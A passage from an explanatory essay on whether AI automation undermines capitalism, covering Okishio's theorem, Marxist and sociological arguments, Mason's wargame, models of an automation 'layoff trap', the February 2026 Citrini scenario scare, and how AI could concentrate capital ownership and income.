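The robot economy is an end state, and profits might still fall on the way to it. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved a theorem about that. Assume that competition equalises profit rates and that real wages, meaning what an hour's pay will buy, stay the same. If firms adopt a technique because it cuts their costs at current prices, then once it has spread and prices have adjusted, the general rate of profit will be higher than before. (This applies to industries whose products go, directly or indirectly, into what workers buy. A cheaper yacht makes no difference.)

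An invented farm that grows corn from seed and labour shows how this works. Every harvest is 100 bushels, and the farm pays its workers in corn, at first one bushel an hour.

| | Old method | New method, same hourly wage | New method, same share for workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Hours of work | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Wages | 40 | 10 | 26.7 |
| Profit | 20 | 30 | 13.3 |
| Rate of profit | 25% | 43% | 15% |

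The new method uses 50% more seed and a quarter of the labour. The rate of profit rises from 25% to 43%, whereas Marx would expect it to fall. It rises because no farmer would have adopted a method that cost more. Okishio proved this for an economy with many industries, where input prices also change.

The last column shows one Marxist reply. Workers used to get two thirds of the harvest left after replacing the seed. If they bargain their way back to that share, the hourly wage rises to 2.67 bushels and the profit rate falls to 15%. A farmer gains by adopting the new method before the others, but all farmers are worse off once everyone has it. This reply is reasonable for an economy with strong unions and scarce labour, but it fits economic redundancy poorly, because redundant workers lose their share when owners no longer need them.

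Andrew Kliman and other defenders of Marx reply instead that the theorem gives inputs and outputs the same prices, whereas farmers buy seed this year and sell corn next year, when better methods have made corn cheaper. Suppose a dollar stands for an hour of labour. Under the old method a bushel embodies two thirds of an hour, so it costs 67 cents. A farmer who uses 70 bushels for seed and wages spends $46.67, of which $40 is for seed. His harvest is worth that $40 plus ten hours of new labour, or $50, so his profit is only 7%. If nothing else changed, the rate would recover year by year towards 43% as seed got cheaper, but with a constant stream of new methods it might never recover.

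Kliman's method gives a profit of zero when applied to the robots. Nobody adds any labour, so the 110 robots at the end of the year are together worth what the 100 were worth at the start, and each has lost about 9% of its price. But the owner still has 10% more robots and can have 10% more bread. She would have trouble repaying a loan if she had borrowed the purchase price at a fixed rate of interest, because her debt would not shrink along with the price of robots. Falling prices would cause that problem, though, and a central bank could in principle prevent it by keeping prices stable.

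So the value version fails as a prediction about owners, who could go on earning a return with no workers, but it survives as a claim about what capitalism is. In *Capital*, Marx describes a Mr Peel who shipped £50,000 worth of provisions and equipment to Western Australia, along with 3,000 working-class people. Once there, they had no need to work for him, and he was left without a servant. Marx concluded that capital is a social relation between owners and people who must sell them their labour, and that money and tools are not capital without it. With robots, Peel could have made a profit without workers, but in Marx's terms he still would not have been a capitalist. He would have been one under the broader definition of capitalism as private ownership, markets and production for profit.

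### Marxists who doubt that machines will get that far

According to Liu, Marx thought mass technological unemployment was unlikely under capitalism, however good the machines. Workers who lose their jobs still have to eat, so they compete for whatever work there is and drive down wages. Marx called them the industrial reserve army. Low wages create new jobs and weaken the incentive to buy machines. On this point, Liu finds Marx less alarmed than Ricardo, although Marx did not think the new jobs would necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones.

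Aaron Benanav and Jason Smith, who both published books on automation in 2020, apply similar reasoning to the present. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, summarises their view that productivity grows at very different speeds in different sectors. Workers who lose their jobs in the fast sectors move into services, where productivity grows slowly, and some return to older forms of dependent labour, so the result is bad jobs more than a lack of jobs. The review also reports the argument that firms have little reason to invest in expensive technology when unions are weak and labour is cheap.

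Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, uses the same parts of Marx but expects the trend to worsen as "runaway productivity growth" widens the gap between the growth of capital and the demand for labour. The British Marxist economist Michael Roberts thinks a fully robotic economy would produce no surplus value, but that falling profitability would cause crises long before then.

Cheap labour slows automation only while machines cost more than the lowest wage people can live on. If a robot costs $8 an hour and layoffs push wages down from $15 to $7, firms will hire people again. But if the robot costs $2 an hour, workers can't compete without accepting less than they need to live. Benanav's scepticism is therefore most convincing for work where AI is still expensive or unreliable.

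### Collins and the closed escape routes

The American sociologist Randall Collins needs no theory of value. Collins (2010), in *Technological Displacement and capitalist crises*, argued that machinery shrank the working class and that the rise of the middle class then saved capitalism. Now computers are squeezing out the middle class too. He listed five ways in which capitalism had escaped such crises before, and thought all of them were closing:

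- New technology created new kinds of jobs, as the factories did after the Luddites broke their machines in 1811. Computers can now take over many of the new jobs as well.
- Markets spread to new countries. But the same process now lets educated workers everywhere compete for office jobs in the rich countries.
- Finance expanded and gave some people an income from investing. Few can live on that, and crashes can wipe it out.
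- Governments invested and hired people. They are short of money, and they can automate their own offices.
- Jobs demanded ever longer schooling, which kept young people out of the labour market and employed their teachers. The cost keeps rising while each qualification buys less.

Randall Collins developed the argument in a chapter of *Does Capitalism Have a Future?* (2013), where he expected capitalism to fail once structural unemployment reached roughly 50% to 70%. US unemployment peaked at about 25% in the Great Depression. In a 2015 lecture he gave the year as 2045, according to The Daily Texan's *UPenn sociology professor predicts demise of capitalism by turn of the century* (2015). His co-author Calhoun opened his own chapter, *What Threatens Capitalism Now?* (2013), by observing that capitalism seemed to be surviving its worst crisis since the Depression.

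The robot example does not weaken this argument, because owners can earn 10% on their machines even in a country where half the population is out of work. Collins expects the damage to come from lost customers and political revolt. The weakest part of his case is the fourth escape route, because a government that could tax the machines' owners could give people money without hiring them. His argument also depends on higher unemployment than even bold forecasters expect soon. In the most extreme scenario by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, US unemployment reaches 11% by 2030 (Mason, 2026, *Will AI kill capitalism?*).

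### Information that resists ownership

Mason's own argument concerns property. A cheeseburger feeds one person, but any number of people can use the same software or aircraft design at once, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. Mason takes this point from the economist Paul Romer, and draws on Kenneth Arrow for the point that intellectual property exists to make information artificially scarce. A firm needs a legal monopoly to profit from a good if the price would otherwise fall to the cost of copying it. Mason would weaken those monopolies, pay the creators and then treat what they made as a public good.

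He also expects part of economic life to leave the market. In *Will AI destroy capitalism?*, published in The New World, he starts from the common prediction that human services will grow as AI takes over office work, and asks whether people will sell those services or exchange them in their free time without money. If they exchange them, capitalism shrinks without necessarily collapsing. He finds early signs of such exchange in communities of AI users who swap their inventions for free.

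The robot economy does not refute this, because even in a productive economy there may be no good reason to let a few firms own the knowledge. But while a model costs little to copy, running it takes chips, buildings and electricity, which only one user can have at a time. Strange Loop Canon's *World 2030*, a simulation of the US economy, starts in late 2026 with 18 gigawatts of dependable power available for AI and demand for 19.4. Even if every model were free, the owners of data centres and power stations could still charge for their use. Mason's argument therefore applies much more to profits from patents, copyright and secrecy than to profits from owning machines.

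### Mason's wargame

In November 2026 Mason published the results of a game in which five factions compete over Britain's future through six electoral cycles up to 2060. The factions are the state, established companies such as Tesco and the high-street banks, the workers, the American AI companies, and China, which wants to flood Europe with cheap goods and open-source AI. Their moves range from attempts at coexistence to a mass strike or a ban on corporate ownership of AI, and the factions hold past moves against one another. Mason played the game with people and also ran it tens of thousands of times on a computer, randomly varying the inputs each time (a Monte Carlo simulation). None of the starting values he tried produced a stable capitalism by 2060.

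The results are remarkably uniform, probably in large part because of the rules. If each electoral cycle carried the same independent chance of breakdown, that chance would have to be about 78% for only one run in 10,000 to get through all six cycles. The cycles are not really independent, because the factions hold grudges, but the calculation shows how strongly the game must favour breakdown. Varying the starting values does not test the effect of the rules, because every run uses the same ones.

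Two of the game's rules look especially important. When support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40% of the electorate, the state must ally with either the established companies or the American ones against the other group. It must do so to avoid fiscal collapse, because Mason assumes that when the wage share collapses only corporation tax is left to fund the government. Real governments also tax spending, property and dividends. The game assumes those taxes could not replace the lost revenue, which is one of the main points in dispute. The British setting also matters because the profits from AI flow abroad, whereas the United States could tax the AI companies itself.

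"No stable capitalism" also covers several different endings. Britain becomes "post-capitalist" in many runs, but in almost all the runs where the state stays democratic, it sides with domestic business and workers against the American companies and accepts second-rate AI as a result. Most people would still call an economy of private firms behind protective barriers capitalist, even if it were unstable and poorer than its rivals.

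Strange Loop Canon's simulation uses different rules. Nine groups, including AI labs, banks, workers and the Federal Reserve, move at the same time every six months, and a referee checks the results against accounting rules. It was run only three times, once without shocks, once with automated checking of AI's work and once with a credit crunch and no bailout. In all three runs, hiring for junior desk jobs falls by around 40%, but in 2030 shares still trade and the Fed still sets interest rates. Four years is too short to test a prediction about 2060. It would be more useful to rerun Mason's game with a British state that can tax land, dividends and consumption, and see how many runs still break down.

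## The argument that firms will automate away their own customers

A supermarket that replaces its cashiers with machines saves all of their wages and loses only what they used to spend in that supermarket. If every employer in the country does the same, they all end up with poorer customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) respond to the objection that firms would stop once they saw the danger. They claim that firms would keep automating even if every one of them foresaw the result.

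### Why nobody stops

In their model, N identical firms sell the same product. A person costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, and by the time a firm has automated a fraction α of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs kα. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product. People who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their old pay through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore takes this much out of the industry's sales:

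ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N. It keeps automating until fitting AI into one more task would cost more than s − ℓ/N. Firms deciding together would count the whole of ℓ. The two rates of automation are

each firm deciding alone: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

all firms deciding together: α = (s − ℓ)/k

With w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, k = 1 and ten firms, automating a task saves 0.70 and costs the industry 0.35 in sales, but the firm that automates it bears only 0.035 of that loss. Firms therefore automate 66.5% of tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 35%. Averaged over all its tasks, each firm gains about 0.061 per task if every firm stops at 35%, but only 0.012 if they all automate 66.5%. Workers' income also falls further, by 47% instead of about 25%.

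The same formula gives the result for a single firm that breaks ranks:

| Gain per task for one firm | Nine rivals automate 35% | Nine rivals automate 66.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| It automates 66.5% | 0.111 | 0.012 |

A firm earns more by automating 66.5% of its tasks whatever its rivals do, so an agreement to automate less would work only if somebody enforced it. An agreement among five of the ten firms would help only partly, because those five would still automate 52.5% of their tasks. Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss in sales, while a very large number of firms would automate 70% and together wipe out the entire gain from automation. If displaced workers recovered none of their pay, ten firms would automate 65% and each would end up 0.08 per task worse off than without AI.

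However, the trap depends on AI being hard to install. If k were 0.3 instead of 1, firms would automate every task whether they decided alone or together, and each would gain 0.20 per task. An industry can't lose more in sales than its workers lose in pay, and cheap AI saves it most of that pay. In this model, firms hurt themselves when AI can replace people but is still expensive or hard to install. Once it is cheap and easy to use, they profit from full automation even though their workers are much poorer.

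### Slowing automation and supporting incomes

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that neither a tax on profits nor a basic income would change the rate of automation. A 50% profits tax halves both what a firm gains from automating a task and what it loses in installation costs and sales, so any task worth automating before the tax is still worth automating after it. This assumes that firms can deduct all their costs, which real tax codes don't always allow. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, adds the same amount to the industry's sales however much a firm automates, so it doesn't affect the firm's decision to automate either.

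A tax on each automated task does affect how much firms automate. In the example, a tax of 0.315 per task charges each firm for the sales it takes from its nine rivals, and firms automate exactly 35% of tasks. But the tax authority would have to count automated tasks, which is hard in a firm that has replaced workers and harder in a new firm that never hired any. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that a country acting alone could push automation abroad.

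A basic income could still support people. One large enough to replace all the lost pay would also restore all the lost sales, but firms would still automate 66.5% of tasks. The authors say it would raise living standards and recommend it as a complement to the automation tax. They add that it could draw new firms into the industry, so that each would bear a smaller share of the lost sales. Firms would then automate more, but the effect is small, since having twenty firms instead of ten would raise automation from 66.5% to about 68%.

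Payments that go only to people who lose their jobs work differently, because they raise η, the share of their pay that displaced workers recover. If η were 60% instead of 30%, firms would automate 68% of tasks and the best joint rate would be 50%. Automation would rise slightly, but much less of it would be wasteful. So a government that cares mainly about incomes may not need to slow automation, provided it can raise the money.

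### What the model leaves out

The paper's basic model assumes that AI produces exactly as much as the person it replaces. If AI produces more, firms automate even further, because each can take a bigger share of sales by outproducing its rivals, but when all of them do it, nobody's share grows. The paper concludes that better AI makes the trap worse. However, it measures the effects in money, and prices fall when firms sell more goods to people who spend no more than before. If output doubled and prices halved throughout the economy, workers whose income had fallen by 47% on average could buy slightly more than before. Someone who had lost a job and kept 30% of their pay would need prices to fall by 70% to buy as much as before. The paper acknowledges that its measure understates the gains from more productive AI.

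Falling wages don't remove the problem. If layoffs pushed the wage down from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 47% of tasks, even though automating 22% would be best for them jointly at that wage.

A bigger omission is that, in the model, none of the money firms spend on AI returns to the industry as sales. At 66.5% automation, each firm pays about 0.20 per task for AI and 0.22 to integrate it. Some of that money could return through the staff, suppliers and shareholders of AI companies. If they and the installers spent half of it on the industry's product, as workers do with their wages, sales would fall by 0.02 per task instead of 0.23. The main result would also reverse, since firms would do best if all of them automated everything, but each one acting alone would stop at about 72%. Half may be far too high, since much of the money could go abroad or into savings, but the size and even the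 direction of the distortion depend on this share, which the model sets at zero.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption in an extension, but the result changes little. If owners spent 30% of their profits on the product, firms would automate 65.2% instead of 66.5%, because each would still bear only a small part of the lost sales it caused.

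### What a central bank could do

That model has no central bank, but in most countries a central bank would respond to a fall in spending by cutting interest rates. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) adds one. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save a larger fraction of their income as they get richer. AI raises the share of tasks that machines do from 40% to 43%, which raises capital's share of income by three percentage points and potential output, the most the economy can produce at full employment, by 10%.

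In the model, if the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, output falls in proportion to the rise in capital's share of income. Output ends up about 7% lower and workers' income about 12% lower, and firms don't invest more because they expect weak sales. With the same technology, if the bank instead keeps everyone employed, output ends up 10% higher and workers' income about 4.5% higher, although workers lose at first because the wage share falls before the new machines are in place.

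If policy fully replaced the lost spending, firms would no longer reduce one another's sales by automating, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's trap would disappear. But central banks may not be able to replace it all. At first, full employment requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, central banks would have to let prices rise. Later, as owners save more, the interest rate needed for full employment falls and may drop below zero, and central banks can't easily cut rates that far. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would hold down firms' costs and support workers' income. They say they are not predicting a slump. They also study a rise of three percentage points in the capital share, far short of economic redundancy. A much larger shift would make it much more likely that the required rate falls below zero.

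### The scare of February 2026

A fictional version of the demand argument reached Wall Street before either of these models did. On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The firm wrote it with the investor Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028, and said at the top that it was a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

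In Citrini's memo, layoffs raise profits, and firms spend the savings on more AI, which allows more layoffs. Most of those who lose their jobs are well-paid office workers, who according to the memo hold half of all jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 to driving for Uber for $45,000. Software companies that had borrowed on the expectation of steady subscription income default, the life insurers that had lent to them get into trouble, and investors begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market. Interest-rate cuts don't help, because cheaper credit won't make an office worker cheaper than an AI agent that does the same job for $200 a month. Citrini called the output that never reaches ordinary people "Ghost GDP".

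The next day, the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, IBM nearly 13% and the investment firm KKR 9%, according to Linas's financial technology newsletter, *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Citrini's memo was not the only cause. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith pointed out that IBM fell when Anthropic announced that its models could handle COBOL, the old programming language that many of IBM's customers depend on. He attributed the rest to traders selling whatever companies the memo named. The fall is better evidence that investors were nervous than that demand was falling, since nobody had learned anything new about customer spending.

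Economists were mostly scathing about the argument. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a senior White House economist had called the idea "science fiction". The economist Brad DeLong, quoted in the journalist Josh Barro's newsletter, called it "a conjuring trick, not an argument". Smith complained that without an explicit model nobody could tell why the economy was supposed to crash. He could think of two vaguely plausible ways a crash could happen, one of them a financial crisis caused by failing businesses, but thought neither likely.

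The fullest reply came from Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. In *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), he argued that if measured output rises, somebody must be buying it, because national accounts record every sale as somebody's spending. Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend some of it, and governments can tax and redistribute the rest. He also expected the price of computing power to limit the spiral. Replacing office workers would take vastly more of it, and if that demand pushed the price above the cost of employing people, firms would keep their workers.

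Flight's accounting undermines "Ghost GDP", because any output in the accounts is also somebody's income and so must reach someone. It is a much weaker objection to the idea of a slump. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the accounts balance and productivity rises, but output falls because machines and people that could have produced more stand idle. The recession Citrini describes also begins with two quarters of falling output. Moreover, limited computing power slows automation only to the extent that chips and electricity are scarce, and investment is meant to relieve that scarcity.

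The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the question of who would buy the products by asking where AI's revenue would come from if nobody could afford anything. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), he argued that prices would fall until most people could buy a great deal. Falling prices would also raise the value of people's savings, encouraging them to spend. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, similarly objected that Citrini stopped at the first step and never considered what people would do with much cheaper intelligence.

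Falling prices help people with savings or some income, but they hurt people with debts. A mortgage stays the same size when wages and prices fall, and Citrini's crisis centers on mortgages. Cowen's reply therefore works better for an economy that has already adjusted than for one that is still adjusting. He claimed only that people would buy the goods, not that everyone would end up happy.

Another response drew on history. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per head grew but wages stagnated. Some commentators took it as partial support for Citrini. It supports Citrini's claim about workers better than the claim about collapse, because output kept growing for decades while wages did not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking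 for a more specific sign, falling profits during mass layoffs. In February 2026 analysts at the Bank of America Institute, whom Lichtenberg quotes, saw profits gaining on wages.

### Who could buy instead

Citrini argued that automation reduces demand because machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. Its memo gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million cut from wages, $15 million goes to AI suppliers. The other $15 million becomes profit or, if rivals are doing the same thing, lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who receive this money hold on to it.

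Owners can spend the money on luxuries, but there are few of them, and Fornaro and Wolf cite evidence that the very rich save a growing share as their wealth rises. Investment can absorb more. Citadel Securities put AI investment at about $650 billion a year in early 2026, or 2% of US GDP, and that money went to suppliers of chips, cables and construction work. The robots described earlier, which spend half their time building more robots, are the extreme case. Much of what such an economy produces is more machines, and owners can keep buying them for as long as they want to own more.

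The weak point is whether owners would want to keep investing. Most investors buy machines because they expect to sell what the machines make, and in Fornaro and Wolf's slump investment stalls because firms expect poor sales. An owner who enjoys being richer for its own sake would invest anyway, and some of the wealthiest people do seem to behave that way. Governments could also order weapons, power stations or research, if they could pay for them.

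AI systems would be customers in only a limited sense. Their owners buy the electricity, chips and buildings they use, so that spending already counts as investment or business costs. Shopping agents, which in Citrini's scenario compare prices and switch suppliers around the clock, spend their users' money. They can move sales from one shop to another, but they add to total sales only if they lead people to save less. An agent that earned money and controlled its own budget would be closer to a real customer, although it would presumably spend more on computing power than on restaurant meals. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) asked what happens to an economy in which one person's spending is another's income when more of that income goes to capital. Total spending could hold up if it shifted from family cars to data centres and yachts, but the companies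 that sell family cars would still fail.

### When the savings run out

Workers' savings also pay for some of the machines, which leads to a different argument that automation might undermine itself. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models people who live for two periods. When young, they are unskilled, earn wages, and save a fixed fraction to buy both machines and their own training. When old, they live on the returns to both. In the model, machines can do the work of the young but make skilled workers more valuable.

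Then machines suddenly become ten times as productive. The old, who own them and have the skills, get a windfall. In the worked example, the wage of the young falls from 5.10 to 2.53, so they save half as much and the next generation starts out with fewer machines and less training. After two more generations, the economy settles at lower wages and higher total output. Skilled workers, who at the start earned the same as the unskilled, now earn ten times as much. Every generation except the one that got the windfall is worse off over its lifetime. In the model, the government could fix this by taxing part of the windfall and sharing it with the young and their descendants.

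Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, in *Robots Are Us*, connected this to the fear about customers. In their model, under certain conditions, "supply reduces demand", because poorer generations can't buy what the smart machines make. They too found that carefully designed redistribution could prevent the damage. But in the paper's 2017 version they warned that forcing companies to make their technology open source could make the damage worse. This is awkward for Mason, who wants to weaken the legal monopolies that keep software expensive. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, still defends the argument, and doubts that enough people can invent the new kinds of work that more optimistic economists count on.

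The harm isn't inevitable even in models of this kind. In *Robots* (2015), Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda found that later generations were more likely to lose when people saved little, and that a large improvement in robots could leave everyone better off in the long run even where a small one did harm. A more basic weakness is that the old in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model spend everything they have, so young people's wages must pay for all new machines. Real owners of capital save a great deal and leave much of it to their heirs.

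The argument that demand will collapse assumes that owners save too much of their growing income, while the argument that investment will run short assumes that they save too little. Because the rich do save more, a collapse in demand is the more plausible danger when income is shifting towards them.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when owners' savings alone could fund continued automation. They treat AI as artificial labour, which does a person's work but which investors can buy, own and multiply like a machine. Breakaway occurs when savings from capital and artificial labour income cover all the investment needed to keep automating. Before that point, automation still relies on workers' savings, so it could lose its funding if it reduces wages too fast.

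Suppose, hypothetically, that total income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of machines and AI receive 40. Workers save 10% of their income and owners save 40%, and automation needs 22 of investment a year to continue. Owners save 16 and workers save 6, so automation still depends on workers' savings. Now AI takes over more of the work, but so inefficiently that total income falls to 95, of which owners receive 60 and workers 35. Owners now save 24, which covers the investment on its own even if the amount needed has risen to 23. Edhan and Hellman find that automation can become self-financing in this way even while it lowers output, because this depends on how much income reaches the people who save it.

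Breakaway can leave workers better or worse off. More artificial labour lowers total pay if it easily replaces people and raises it if it mostly complements them. People who keep their jobs may earn as much as before or more, even as the number of jobs shrinks. Breakaway also doesn't prevent a slump. In the example, workers still save 3.5, so the country saves 27.5 in total but invests only 23. Unless owners spend or invest the remaining 4.5, or lower interest rates lead somebody to spend it, that much of the economy's output has no buyer.

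## The view that capitalism survives and its owners take nearly everything

If owners can pay for further automation from their own savings, as in Edhan and Hellman's breakaway, and also buy enough of what the machines make, the economy no longer depends on workers as savers or customers. Markets and private property could then continue while nearly all income went to the machines' owners. In December 2025 Trammell and Patel argued that full automation would lead to this unless governments redistributed heavily.

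A milder version of this view does not depend on full automation. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, points out that data centres absorb investment that would otherwise build houses and factories, and employ very few people for the money invested. He expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment. He also thinks a falling labour share does more damage because ownership is so concentrated that the gains go mainly to a small group that already has great political influence.

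### Who owns capital now

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. Shares in listed companies are even more concentrated. In 2023 the richest 1% owned 54% of the shares held by American households, and the bottom half owned 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stocks. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for stock ownership well above 0.9.

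Unequal wealth has a limited effect on incomes as long as most income comes from work. If all income came from capital, and everyone's capital earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

But some people's capital would probably earn more than others'. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses don't help make chips, robots or electricity. Very rich people might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, but would have no use for a modest house near Kansas City. Land could become valuable if solar panels and robot factories covered the countryside, but the land itself, apart from its location, accounts for little of a house's price. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres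 of pasture in Montana. The rest of the price is for the building, which wears out, and, in cities, for being near other people, which would matter less if nobody went there to work. A paid-off house would still give its owner somewhere to live, which offers some protection against poverty even if the house's value falls far behind that of robots.

Albrecht objects that the argument skips a stage between today's economy and one in which capital receives everything. If obsolescence stops accumulation, as in his model, capital's share of income might settle at 60%, 70% or 80%.

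For a rough estimate of the inequality that would remain, suppose wages have a Gini coefficient of 0.28, capital income has one of 0.75, and the people with the highest wages also own the most capital. The coefficient for total income is then the average of the two, weighted by their shares of income.

| Capital's share of income | Gini coefficient for income |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.52 |
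| 75% | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.75 |

With capital's share at 75%, the United States would match South Africa's record inequality even if wealth became no more concentrated than it is now. Narrowing pay gaps would make little difference. The columnist Matt Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, suggests that AI could narrow them by making expert office work cheap. But even if every worker earned the same wage, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.56. So if Albrecht is right, the extreme case never arrives, but the United States could still become as unequal as any country on record.

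### When inequality would level off

After full automation, according to Trammell and Patel, income inequality would stop rising if everyone

- faced the same tax rate,
- suffered no shocks to their wealth,
- saved the same fraction of their income, and
- earned the same return.

Everybody's wealth would then grow at the same rate, so each family's share would stay the same. They suggest that the Gini coefficient might settle at 0.95, the figure for a country where 5% of people split all the income equally and the rest get nothing.

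They doubt that people would save equally or earn equal returns. Suppose two families each own $1 million, capital earns 20% a year, and nobody earns a wage. One family saves 90% of its income and the other saves half, so their wealth grows by 18% and 10% a year. After 30 years the first family is eight times as rich as the second. At a return of 5%, it would be less than twice as rich, so higher returns make differences in saving matter much more.

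The rich have historically saved more than the poor, and once machines could replace workers, the saving of the rich would no longer limit inequality by pushing up wages. Competition for status could widen the gap further. In his Forethought essay, Trammell suggests that some rich people will compete by owning more than their rivals instead of by spending, and that wealth will gradually concentrate in their hands.

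Obsolescence would slow this spiral but might not stop it. Albrecht's model assumes that all savers want the same return for waiting, but savers differ. If the return settles at 3%, a family that wants 5% would rather sell its capital and spend the money, and a family content with 3% would buy it. Ownership of capital could therefore keep concentrating after the total stock had stopped growing.

The largest American university endowments also earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Even if AI gave everyone with the same budget the same advice, a larger budget would still buy better advice.

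Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. Imagine a yearly bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Someone who stakes everything each year has less than a 1% chance of having any money left after ten years, while someone who never bets gains nothing. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth, the right stake is 20% of one's wealth, which gives typical growth of about 2% a year. Trammell and Patel point out that if people save equally and have the same opportunities, those who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given enough time.

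### Firms that small investors cannot buy

New firms often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own a stake. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the increase mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders cannot easily value. A small investor can't investigate a secret technology and will pay less for a share than a large investor who can. Publishing the details would help the small investor but could also help competitors. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, firms would have even less reason to list their shares, since everyone else would have little money to invest.

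Their main example is already out of date. They wrote that an American could not invest directly in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, through a retirement account, while the sultan of Oman could. SpaceX owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and SpaceX went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares offered for small investors, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

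Most of the growth had already happened, though. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in its last private funding round in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Small investors missed that rise of roughly half in six months. The offering sold only about 5% of the company and reserved about 1% of the company for small investors, although anyone can now buy from existing shareholders. Buying shares also brings little say in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run it indefinitely through a special share.

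The public has therefore been able to invest in AI companies more than the essay suggested, but only after much of the companies' growth. Governments could let people invest earlier. Trammell and Patel suggest loosening the rules for listed companies, or letting banks invest their customers' savings more freely. Neither change would help people who have nothing to invest.

### Whether AI companies can keep high profits

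Bruenig thinks it unlikely that a handful of AI companies will collect most of what other firms save on wages, as many people fear, because those companies would have to sell AI far above its cost while customers could easily switch to something cheaper. When he wrote in March 2026, OpenRouter, a service for switching between language models, offered 650 of them. Many were open models, which anyone with a powerful enough computer can run for free, and he judged some of them to be at or near the level of the leading commercial ones. By December the best open models trailed the leading ones by some months.

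Competition from cheap models limits what the leading companies can charge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. Some customers evidently thought the better model was worth about 22 times the price.

Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* predicts that competition will push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it, leaving little lasting profit in the models themselves. But it also says AI companies could profit by building products on top of their models and making it hard for business customers to leave. Their current accounts can't settle whether they will make lasting profits. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is profitable and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026,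 but it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. It will need far larger profits to earn a good return on that.

Even if competition holds AI companies' profits down, capital's share of income could still rise. Economists call the return an investor needs in order to invest the normal return, and anything above it rent. Competition removes only the rent. Dmitriev's robot owners, for example, earned 10% a year without any monopoly. In an economy with enormous numbers of machines and hardly any workers, normal returns alone could make up most of income. Trammell and Patel also note that railways enriched the people who shipped goods on them more than the people who built or owned them. Much of the gain from AI might likewise go to the owners of firms that use it. Bruenig's argument therefore makes it less likely that three or four companies take everything, but it has little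 bearing on how much owners as a whole would take.

### Inheritance instead of earnings

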